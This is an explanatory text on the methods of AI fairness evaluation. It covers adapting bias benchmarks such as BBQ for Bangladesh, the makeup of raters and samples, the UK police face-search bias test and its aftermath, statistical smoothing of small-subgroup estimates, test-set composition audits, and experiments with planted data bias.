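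In *BanglaBBQ*, Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 343 templates in BBQ's released files and removed 203 as unsuitable for Bangladesh. They removed 20 of the 25 religion templates because these concerned either groups rarely found in Bangladesh, such as Mormons, or Western views of Muslims. Another removed template linked beards with poverty, but a beard in Bangladesh can be a sign of religious observance. They replaced American details in the remaining 140 templates where necessary, such as changing Walmart to Shwapno, a local supermarket chain.

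They then wrote 466 templates about marital status, regional origin, education, mental health, and the political attitudes of different age groups. These include stereotypes about divorced women, tea-garden workers and graduates of religious schools. Bangladeshi raters checked the templates, and 360 remained in the main test. In September and October 2026, Gomes and colleagues tested four models released in 2025. The scores below are for questions that the text does not answer.

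| Model | New templates, English | New templates, Bangla | Adapted templates, English | Adapted templates, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.48 | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.22 | not tested | not tested |

An evaluator who used only the adapted American templates would have found much less bias in the two Qwen models, especially in English. Part of the difference may arise because raters screened the new templates but not the adapted ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.48 on the new templates that the raters accepted and 0.18 on those they rejected.

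Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low in English mostly because it answered "unknown" to 80% of the questions, compared with 37% for GPT-4.1-mini. Judging from the scores, when the models did name someone, Gemini followed the stereotype 86% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 88%. The two models might therefore be similarly biased if a user insisted on an answer.

Small changes in wording also affect the scores. GPT-4.1-mini's English score ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 across three versions of the instructions. In a trial run, models almost never chose a literal Bangla translation of "unknown", so Gomes and colleagues used "not enough information" instead. Differences between the languages depend partly on that decision.

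Adapting a test can also remove groups from it. BanglaBBQ has no templates on sexual orientation, because BBQ's rely on American identities and Gomes and colleagues thought the community concerned would need to validate new ones. It also leaves out BBQ's transgender templates, which do not fit the identity of hijra, a distinct gender group in Bangladesh. The test therefore avoids misleading questions but cannot measure how a model treats these groups. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) kept both gender and sexual orientation for the Philippines, on the grounds that the country's history as an American colony makes the stereotypes comparable.

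### Samples of real conversations

Items written for a test can isolate the effect of a single word, but they cannot show how often a bias appears in ordinary use. To measure that, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote between late 2023 and early January 2024. They generated new answers to the first message of each conversation as if the user had a different name.

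Eloundou and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, compare the answers to users with male and female names, without labels showing which was which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. For example, if a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name, 25% of pairs will match the stereotype by chance and 25% will reverse it, so the net rate is zero.

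Eloundou and colleagues found that, for random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model they tested. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and for writing a story it exceeded 2% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The random sample reflects how subscribers used ChatGPT. For the results by task, the researchers sampled up to 20,000 prompts for each of 66 tasks, so that common tasks would not outweigh rare ones. But the 66 tasks cover only about 30% of prompts.

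A sample of real use also leaves out some people, in this case those who did not subscribe, who wrote in other languages, or whose data OpenAI could not analyse. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* adds that the study covered only two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, and common US names. The measured rates describe conversations in which ChatGPT knew the user's name, which were only about 15% of the total.

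Replaying the same message under different names also cannot detect bias related to how people write. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of messages in standard English correctly but only 85% of those in other forms of English. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B write in other forms, it will be right 94% of the time for A and 91% for B. A test that replays every message under both names will show no gap, because the name doesn't affect the chatbot's accuracy. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as less educated or less proficient in English.

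OpenAI was still using this method in 2026, when its safety report on GPT-5.6 listed a test of first-person fairness (fairness towards the user) as its only bias evaluation. A model could do well on such a test and still stereotype the people its users ask about, such as job applicants. BBQ tests for that kind of bias, but only in short invented scenes. Evaluators need both kinds of test because each covers situations the other leaves out.

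### Who the raters are

The raters who decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype or an answer is harmful are also a sample. For CrowS-Pairs, Nangia and colleagues had five Americans check each sentence pair and counted the writer as a sixth vote. They kept a pair only if at least three of the six considered it valid, and removed 490 of the original 2,000. They note that the resulting dataset covers only biases that are widely acknowledged in the United States.

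Majority votes tend to remove stereotypes that only some people recognise. Gomes and colleagues kept a new template only if a majority of three English-language raters identified the group it targeted. A stereotype that 90% of possible raters recognise has a 97% chance of passing such a vote, but one that only 30% recognise, perhaps because they belong to the group it targets, has a 22% chance. The same three people, all university students, judged every template in English, so a stereotype familiar mainly to older or rural Bangladeshis could easily have been removed.

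StereoSet's official labels may largely reflect the opinion of one of its five annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that this annotator agreed with the official labels 96.6% of the time, while the others agreed about 85% of the time.

Raters' biases can also hide a system's errors. Zhang and colleagues describe a hate-speech dataset in which crowdworkers labelled tweets in African-American English as offensive nearly twice as often as tweets in standard English with similar meanings. If a moderation system makes the same mistake, a test that uses these labels will count its answers as correct.

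OpenAI used raters from the crowdwork platform Prolific to check whether GPT-4o's judgements matched people's. It recruited women and men for the gender comparison, and equal numbers from the two groups for each race comparison. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The weaker correlations for race make OpenAI's finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes less certain, especially for Hispanic users.

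Recruiting a diverse group of raters does not help much if evaluators publish only the average. Suppose 60% of Hispanic raters and 10% of white raters find an answer harmful. With equal numbers of each, the average is 35%, which describes neither group. If 19% of the raters are Hispanic and the rest are white, the average falls to about 20%, although neither group's ratings have changed. If evaluators report each group's ratings separately, readers can see the disagreement and decide whose view should count.

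PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, allows such comparisons because it links ratings of 21 language models to the characteristics of the 1,500 people who gave them. The raters came from 75 countries, which is unusually broad. But Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, so the sample leaves out people who do not speak English or do not do paid work online.

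## Group sizes and group mix: how many of each, and in what proportion

Evaluators have to decide how many cases to take from each group, whether they recruit people or write questions. Equal numbers usually give the most precise measurement of the gap between groups. Numbers proportional to the target population show which group bears most of the errors.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a system errs on 5% of group A and 8% of group B, and the evaluators pick people at random within each group. The standard error of the gap is roughly how far the measured gap will typically be from the true one. With error rates *p* and group sizes *n*:

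$$\text{standard error of the gap} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

With 500 people from each group, the standard error of the difference in error rates is 1.6 percentage points. With 900 from A and 100 from B, it is 2.8 points, almost all of it due to the small number from B. With that 9-to-1 split, evaluators would need about 3,260 people to match the precision of 1,000 people split evenly. The best split takes slightly more people from the group with the higher error rate, but in this example that barely improves precision.

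The same formula gives the number of people needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Detecting a gap between error rates of 5% in group A and 8% in group B takes about 1,060 people per group. If B's rate were 6.5%, halving the gap, it would take about 3,800. Comparing true positive rates takes more people, because only actual positives count. If 10% of each group have the disease that a system looks for, evaluators need 10,600 people per group to get 1,060 positives.

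A test set split evenly between groups misrepresents each group's share of the errors when the groups are not equally common among users. If 90% of users belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the system fails 5% of A and 8% of B, then among 1,000 users it fails 45 members of A and 8 of B, so 85% of the errors fall on A. In a test set of 500 people from each group, it fails 25 members of A and 40 of B, so only 38% fall on A.

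### Many recordings of a few people

These formulas assume that each result comes from a different person. Ten photographs of one woman provide less information than photographs of ten women, because a system that confuses her with someone else once is likely to do it again. If each person supplies *m* photographs, the test set is worth about this many independent ones:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{\text{number of photographs}}{1 + (m-1) \times \rho}$$

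The correlation *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same person are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If 60 people supply ten photographs each and *ρ* is 0.4, the 600 photographs give about as much information as 130 photographs of different people.

Treating several clips from the same speaker as independent can change a study's conclusions. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed a well-known test of five companies' speech recognition systems, which had 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers, an average of 41 clips each. When they treated every clip as independent, race and gender seemed to interact, meaning that the gap between Black and white speakers differed between men and women. Averaging each speaker's clips first made the confidence intervals much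 wider, and the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though race and gender each still made a clear difference.

### A test of the UK police's face search

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a source such as a security camera. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test of the software. The full test results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025).

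The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, recruited from the police cadets, a youth organisation, and from agencies that supply actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between women and men of three ethnicities. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The software returns only faces whose similarity score is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but lower thresholds produced large differences between groups.

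| Group | People | False positive rate at 0.8 | Standard error | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 points | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 points | 38.6% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 points | 71.6% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 26.8% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 14.9% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 8.4% |

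For women and men together, the rates at 0.8 were 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black people.

Because the groups were roughly equal in size, the laboratory could estimate that the true rate for Black women is probably between 5% and 15%. If it had recruited 401 people in proportion to the census, about eight would have been Black women, and the standard error would have been around 7 points, too large to rule out a rate near zero. Using repeated photographs of the same women also reduced precision. If the 60 Black women supplied the average number of photographs, they account for about 590 searches, but about 130 independent searches would give the same standard error of 2.6 points.

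The rate for white people is much less certain in relative terms. Its standard error is as large as the rate itself, which happens when only one person in a group has any false positives, so the figure of 0.04% probably comes from a single search. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. One more false positive for a white woman would have roughly halved that ratio, but the difference between the two rates would still have been almost 10 percentage points.

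The difference in false positive rates between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%) came entirely from Black women. Among Asian and white people, women had slightly fewer false positives than men. If the ethnic mix had matched the census, the rates would have been about 0.8% for women and 0.5% for men. In Gender Shades, the mix of skin types had a similar effect on the gap between women and men.

Another 24 people were of mixed or other ethnicity, and the laboratory published no separate results for them. A rate based on so few people would have been imprecise. It would probably also have been too low, because the custody photographs came only from the six groups in the table and so included few faces similar to theirs.

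### When a gap counts as fair

The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system is therefore more likely to pass when evaluators recruit fewer people, because a gap then has to be larger to be significant.

In the test of how often the software found people who were in the database, it found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men at a threshold of 0.9. This 7-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance, although the true gap could be as large as 14 points. The smaller gap of 4.4 points between white people (91.3%) and Black people (86.9%) was significant because those groups were larger. A better approach would be to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit, as Anterior did in its audit of insurance decisions.

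At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and at most 0.4% for every other group. The laboratory judged this difference too small to be significant. It would have needed about 650 different people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 1.2% from zero.

Running many comparisons creates the opposite risk, that a difference will appear significant by chance. The laboratory made 12 main comparisons without adjusting for their number. If the groups did not differ at all and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The differences in false positives between ethnicities, and between Black women and Black men, would remain significant after an adjustment, but the overall difference between women and men would not.

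### Who appears in the false results

A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, because that person may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted these people by group. It first used equal numbers of searches for each group, then weighted the searches to match census or police arrest figures. The next table covers the top-ranked candidate at a threshold of 0.7.

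| Mix of people searched for | Even | Census | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that return a false candidate | 34% | 15% | 13% |
| Asian women's share of false candidates | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Asian men's share | 19% | 15% | 27% |
| Black women's share | 37% | 15% | 9% |
| Black men's share | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| White women's share | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| White men's share | 4% | 16% | 29% |

In every 1,000 searches, the top candidate would wrongly be a Black woman about 126 times with the even mix and 12 times with the arrest mix. For white men, the number would rise from about 14 to 38. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than the algorithm's bias. This is true of the shares in the table, but a search for a Black woman who is not in the database returns a false candidate 72% of the time, whatever the mix.

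The conclusion also depends on the threshold. If each group's false positive rate at 0.8 is applied to the arrest mix, Asian men would account for 7% of the searches but about 70% of those with false positives, while white men would account for 69% of the searches and none of the false positives. But the 86 white men provided only about 840 searches, so their true rate could be around 0.4%, in which case they would account for almost a third of the false positives. An even split is therefore a poor way to find out who bears most of the errors, because the total depends heavily on the largest group, whose error rate evaluators need to know very precisely.

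The laboratory changed the mix of people searched for but not the mix in the database, which held about 30,000 photographs from each of the six groups. If the real database followed the arrest figures, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men. A search for a Black woman would then be compared with about six times as many photographs from her own group as in the test, and a search for a white man with more than 400 times as many from his. At the same threshold, both searches would produce more false positives than in the test, and the ratio of false positives between the groups could be much smaller.

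No one outside the police knows the real mix of searches, and it may match neither the census nor the arrest figures. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises figures the Guardian published on a different system, which officers in South Wales use on their phones. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025, 11% of those arrested and about 7% of the population.

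### What the police and government did

The Home Office knew about the problem long before it published the results. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones said that the laboratory shared its first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs were told about the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to DESIblitz, the police lead for the database said the reversal was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

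Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 only reduced the share of people found from 99% to 92%, which suggests that many of the lost matches were false. But the test used sharp, well-framed photographs. Correct matches from security cameras probably have lower scores, so a higher threshold could remove many of them too.

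The police have not said which threshold they use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software has a more than 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. In the test, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

The results appeared on 4 December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have heard about the bias until the previous week. The Home Office responded to concerns about the software by saying that a trained operator and an investigator check every potential match. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The APCC, which represents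 elected police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

Those human checks did not always work. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators had not known that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

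The government has bought a replacement from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm was accurate, with no significant differences between groups. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office went further, calling the algorithm "without bias", and said forces could start using it in 2027. But the laboratory used a similar test set, so finding no significant difference does not rule out a gap of several points. The same caution applies to the laboratory's test of Corsight's software for live cameras. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences at two of the three thresholds considered.

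The government also promised a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. By mid-November 2026, it had not put the bill before Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how national technical standards would emerge. Those standards could specify how many people from each group a bias test needs.

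### Borrowing information from other groups

Even a large test set has few people in some intersectional groups. Herlihy and colleagues describe a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes that includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity gives 32 groups, eight of which have fewer than ten people. If a system made no errors on six people, its true error rate for their group could still be as high as about 40%.

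Confidence intervals can be unreliable in small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, therefore uses a different method to calculate intervals for ranking scores when a group has 50 people or fewer.

Bayesian methods make small groups' estimates more stable by combining each group's own result with what the other groups suggest. In the simplest version:

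$$\text{estimate} = \text{overall rate} + w \times (\text{group's measured rate} - \text{overall rate}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here *τ* is how much the true rates typically vary between groups, *σ*² is the variance of a single result, and *n* is the group's size. Analysts can estimate *τ* from how much more the measured rates vary than chance would explain.

Suppose the overall error rate is 8%, true rates typically vary by 5 points across groups (*τ*), and the system errs on three of the ten people in one group. The weight *w* is 0.25, so the estimate for that group is 13.6% instead of 30%. If the system erred on 150 of 500 people, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate 28.8%. For groups of ten, weighting roughly halves the typical error of the estimate, provided the assumption about *τ* is right.

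*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses what groups have in common to estimate each group's error rate. It models this rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute, such as sex or age, and an effect for the particular combination. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on results for other Hispanic people, other women and other people over 80. The method also estimates from the data how large each kind of effect is likely to be.

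SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same AI model. Each organisation needs to share only the size and average result of each group, plus an estimate of how much individual results vary, so no individual records have to leave it. Khodak and colleagues tested this with an income model trained on Californians, treating each of the other states and Puerto Rico as a separate organisation with a small sample. In a typical state, SureMap halved the error in the estimated group rates, and it made the estimates worse in only two of the 50 places. On speech recordings, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5, but that test used artificial clusters of recordings in place of organisations.

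These gains may not carry over to the smallest groups. Khodak and colleagues needed to know the true rates to check the estimates, so they left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data.

### Regression over group attributes

Herlihy and colleagues use regression to similar effect. They fit a model that predicts each group's measured error rate from its attributes, with a separate term for every combination, and add a penalty on the size of the effects:

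$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{(\text{predicted rate} - \text{measured rate})^2}{\text{variance of measured rate}} + \lambda \times \text{total size of the effects}$$

The model reproduces the measured rates when there is no penalty (*λ* = 0) and gives every group the same rate when the penalty is very large. In between, a combination such as Hispanic women over 80 gets its own effect only if the data support it strongly enough. Herlihy and colleagues choose *λ* by checking how well the model predicts results that were not used to fit it.

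They drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. Regression estimates were much more accurate than the measured rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Without regression, evaluators would need about 56% more people to get intervals that narrow. An earlier Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true rate too often. Simple shrinkage towards the overall rate, as in the example of ten people, was about as accurate as regression.

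Regression can also adjust for possible explanations for a gap, such as a patient's previous hospital visits. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues still found differences between groups in overall accuracy and false positive rates after adjusting for such factors. They detected no differences in false negative rates, but the intervals were so wide that they attributed this to the small sample and did not conclude that the groups fared equally.

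### When smoothing hides a real gap

All these methods become more accurate on average by pulling the estimates for unusual groups towards those for the others. Khodak and colleagues warn that this biases the results towards "less disparity" and can make a system look fairer than it is. In the example of ten people, if the group's true error rate is 30%, the estimate will average 13.6%, and a 22-point gap from the overall rate will look like less than 6 points.

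The danger is greatest when a system fails on a particular combination of attributes. Suppose an analyst modelled the police software's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8 with separate effects for ethnicity and sex but none for their combinations, and gave the six groups equal weight. The model would estimate 6.4% for Black women and 3.9% for Black men, when the measured rates were 9.9% and 0.4%. It would also estimate a rate below zero for white men. SureMap and Herlihy and colleagues' regression include an effect for each combination, so their estimates would not be that far off, but they could get closer to this model's estimates the fewer Black women there were in the test.

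Evaluators should publish each group's size and measured rate alongside the smoothed estimate, with confidence intervals for both the measured rate and the estimate. Smoothed estimates are useful for deciding which groups to investigate first. But if the test data includes only six people from a group, the group's smoothed estimate mostly reflects the system's performance on everyone else, and evaluators need to recruit more people from that group before they can call the system fair to them.

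## Checking a test set: composition audits, outside data and planted bias

Evaluators often use a test set that somebody else built, and they rarely know everything about how the cases were chosen. To check it, they can compare its make-up with the target population or run the same model on data from elsewhere. Researchers also plant a known bias in a dataset to see how much it changes the scores.

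### Comparing a test set with a reference population

A composition audit compares the share of each category in the test set with its share in a reference population, such as a census or a hospital's full list of patients. A simple measure is the total variation distance:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\text{categories}} \left| \text{share in test set} - \text{share in population} \right|$$

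The distance is 0 if the test set and the population have identical shares in every category, and 1 if they have no category in common. It equals the share of the test set that would have to change category to match the population.

Suppose a developer wants to test a system for a hospital at Stanford in California, but has only chest X-rays from Boston. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the make-up of a large public collection from each place.

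| Patients' race | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.1% | 10.5% | 7.4 points |
| Black | 15.6% | 5.4% | 10.2 points |
| White | 61.0% | 56.4% | 4.6 points |
| Other | 20.3% | 27.8% | 7.5 points |

The differences add up to 29.7 points, so the distance is 0.149. Some distance can arise by chance. A random sample of 100 people from a population with four equal groups will be at a distance of about 0.07 from that population on average.

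The distance also limits how far a mismatch can move an error rate. If the people in each category of the test set are typical of that category, then:

$$\text{error in the measured rate} \le \text{distance} \times (\text{highest error rate} - \text{lowest error rate})$$

In the worked example at the start, cases that were easy for the system made up 80% of group B but 95% of B's test set. The distance between these two mixes is 0.152, and the error rates for hard and easy cases differ by 15 points. Multiplying the two gives 2.3 points, which is how much the test understated B's error rate.

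An audit by age, sex and race would not have found this. Suppose half of group B is under 50, and 80% of the cases in each age band are easy. The evaluators test 210 people from each band, 200 easy cases and 10 hard ones. The distance for age is 0, but the measured error rate is still 5.7% instead of 8%.

Evaluators can miss a mismatch even in the recorded variables if they check them one at a time. If a population has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, a test set with 40% young women, 10% older women, 10% young men and 40% older men matches it exactly on age and on sex. Across the four combinations, however, the distance is 0.3. The X-ray collections also differ in how race and sex combine. Women account for 60% of the images of Black patients in Boston but only about half of those at Stanford.

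The mix of illnesses can differ more between datasets than the mix of people. According to labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, 39.8% of the Boston images and 10.0% of the Stanford ones show nothing wrong, a distance of 0.298, twice the distance for race. An audit should therefore include outcomes and anything else that makes a case hard, such as the type of scanner. An audit cannot include categories that nobody recorded, and *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), on heart ultrasound, calls for more specific categories than health records usually contain, for example to identify multiracial patients.

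The result also depends on the choice of reference population. HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia, does not record skin type. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of 20 images of lighter skin for every image of darker skin, compared with a ratio of 22 to 1 in the source population. The collection therefore closely matches its source population in skin tone, but it would fail an audit against the patients of a clinic in Lagos or Bogotá.

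### Running the same model on outside data

Morales-Forero and colleagues trained five standard image classifiers on HAM10000 to separate malignant lesions from benign ones, then tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia. Of these, 107 showed lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and 58 showed darker skin (types IV to VI).

Predictive representativity is a group's score minus the score for everyone tested. A model passes if the difference stays within a tolerance the people responsible have chosen. ResNet50, for example, correctly classified 66% of lesions on darker skin and 78% of all lesions, a difference of −12 points.

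The next table gives the results by skin type. Precision is the share of lesions marked as malignant that really are.

| Classifier | True positive rate, lighter / darker | False positive rate, lighter / darker | Precision, lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89% / 79% | 29% / 41% | 90% / 48% |
| DenseNet121 | 95% / 89% | 61% / 62% | 82% / 41% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90% / 95% | 50% / 69% | 84% / 40% |
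| EfficientNetV2B0 | 85% / 74% | 61% / 69% | 80% / 34% |
| VGG16 | 97% / 95% | 89% / 100% | 75% / 32% |

The gap in precision that Morales-Forero and colleagues emphasise is more than 40 points for most of the classifiers, but much of it comes from the test set. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant (74%), compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin (33%). When a smaller share of lesions is malignant, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the classifier works equally well on both groups.

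ResNet50's precision is 41 points lower on darker skin than on lighter skin. If 74% of the lesions on darker skin had been malignant, as on lighter skin, and the model's true and false positive rates had stayed the same, its precision on darker skin would have been 84%, only 5 points lower than on lighter skin. If 33% of lesions had been malignant in both groups, the gap would have been 12 points.

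Low precision means more false alarms, although Morales-Forero and colleagues also describe it as a risk of mistaking cancer for a harmless lesion. The true positive rate reflects missed cancers, and for darker skin it was calculated from 19 malignant lesions. ResNet50 found 15 of them, so its actual true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The stronger evidence of unequal performance is that all five classifiers had a higher false positive rate on darker skin, although the difference for DenseNet121 was under 1 percentage point and all five were tested on the same few images.

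Other collections avoid unequal prevalence. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images include 208 images of the lightest skin types (49 malignant) and 207 of the darkest (48 malignant). A gap in precision between these two groups would be much harder to attribute to prevalence.

Testing on the Colombian images did reveal a failure that testing on the original data had missed. VGG16 raised a false alarm on 44% of benign lesions in HAM10000 and 96% of those from Bogotá. The study also shows a gap between lighter and darker skin in the Bogotá images. But HAM10000 has no skin-type labels, so nobody can calculate the same gap there or tell whether the change of dataset created it.

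Yang and colleagues measured the gap between groups in how often a model missed an illness, both on Boston X-rays and on outside data. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the models on a combination of five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

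Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. The table counts the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping by how closely fairness gaps in Boston tracked those elsewhere.

| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Stronger | 8 |

The correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race. In the second case, a hospital that chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston would tend to get one with a larger gap elsewhere.

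A gap changes when the move affects one group more than another:

$$\text{change in gap} = \text{change in women's error rate} - \text{change in men's error rate}$$

In one example, Yang and colleagues tested a model at Stanford and then in Boston. At Stanford, it misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at about the same rate. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of about 3 points between them.

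Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the results for race come from a single outside hospital. Researchers also disagree about how much of the gaps in chest X-ray collections comes from the models and how much from the mix of patients.

If a system's results differ on outside data, at least one of the two test sets does not represent the place the other came from. The difference alone does not show which set is closer to the target population, or whether the patients, the equipment or the labelling caused it. Two test sets can also agree and both be wrong, for example if two hospitals' data both leave out patients without insurance and the system fails more often on those patients.

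### Planting a known bias

Evaluators can't use either check to find out what a model would score on unbiased data, because they have no such data. Researchers can instead take data they are willing to treat as fair and add a known bias to a copy. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) added bias only to the training data. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, also added it to the test data, so they could score the same model on biased and unbiased versions of the same test set.

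They used records of 649 students in a Portuguese course and about 14,700 students on two online courses. Women and girls passed slightly more often than men and boys, by between 2.5 and 5.7 percentage points. Legast and colleagues also made a smaller version of the Portuguese data in which the pass rates were equal. They treated male students as the disadvantaged group and planted four kinds of bias, each at several strengths:

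- Label bias subtracts a penalty from male students' marks, adds random noise, and then applies the pass mark.
- Random selection removes male students regardless of their marks.
- Self-selection removes male students with low marks more often than those with high marks.
- Malicious selection removes male students who passed and female students who failed.

If marks ran from 0 to 20 and the pass mark was 10, a label-bias setting of 0.3 would lower every male student's mark by 3. A male student who earned 12 would have a failing mark of 9 in the biased records.

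A small example shows how such records affect a fairness test. Suppose 80 of 100 boys and 80 of 100 girls deserve to pass, but the records wrongly list 20 of the deserving boys as failing. One model reproduces every record, and another passes all the deserving students and no others.

| | Model that copies the records | Model that passes the deserving |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in pass rates | 20 points | 0 |
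| Accuracy on biased records | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on deserved results | 90% | 100% |
| Equalised-odds gap on biased records | 0 | 50 points |
| Equalised-odds gap on deserved results | 25 points | 0 |

When the model is measured against what the students deserve, closing the gap in pass rates makes it both fairer and more accurate. An evaluator with only the biased records will conclude that the same change lowers accuracy by 10 points. Many researchers regard such a trade-off between fairness and accuracy as unavoidable.

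Legast and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They applied eight methods for making models fairer and scored the resulting models on both versions of the test set. Under label bias, two methods that change a model's least confident predictions did best on the unbiased test set for one of the online courses. On the biased test set, they scored poorly for both fairness and accuracy. Removing students' sex from the training data scored well on the biased test set but lost a lot of accuracy on the unbiased one.

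Under malicious selection, removing sex from the data made models for that course fairer and more accurate on the unbiased test set. So did reweighing, which counts some training cases more than others. On the biased test set, accuracy was lower and the gap in pass rates did not improve.

The trade-off disappeared in that several methods improved fairness and accuracy together, but not every method worked. One method, which relabels training cases, helped against label bias but created a new gap under selection bias. The kind of bias also determined which scores an evaluator could trust. Label bias left the measured gap in pass rates unchanged, since that gap does not depend on recorded outcomes, but it distorted accuracy and equalised odds, often severely. Self-selection and malicious selection distorted all three measures, though usually by less.

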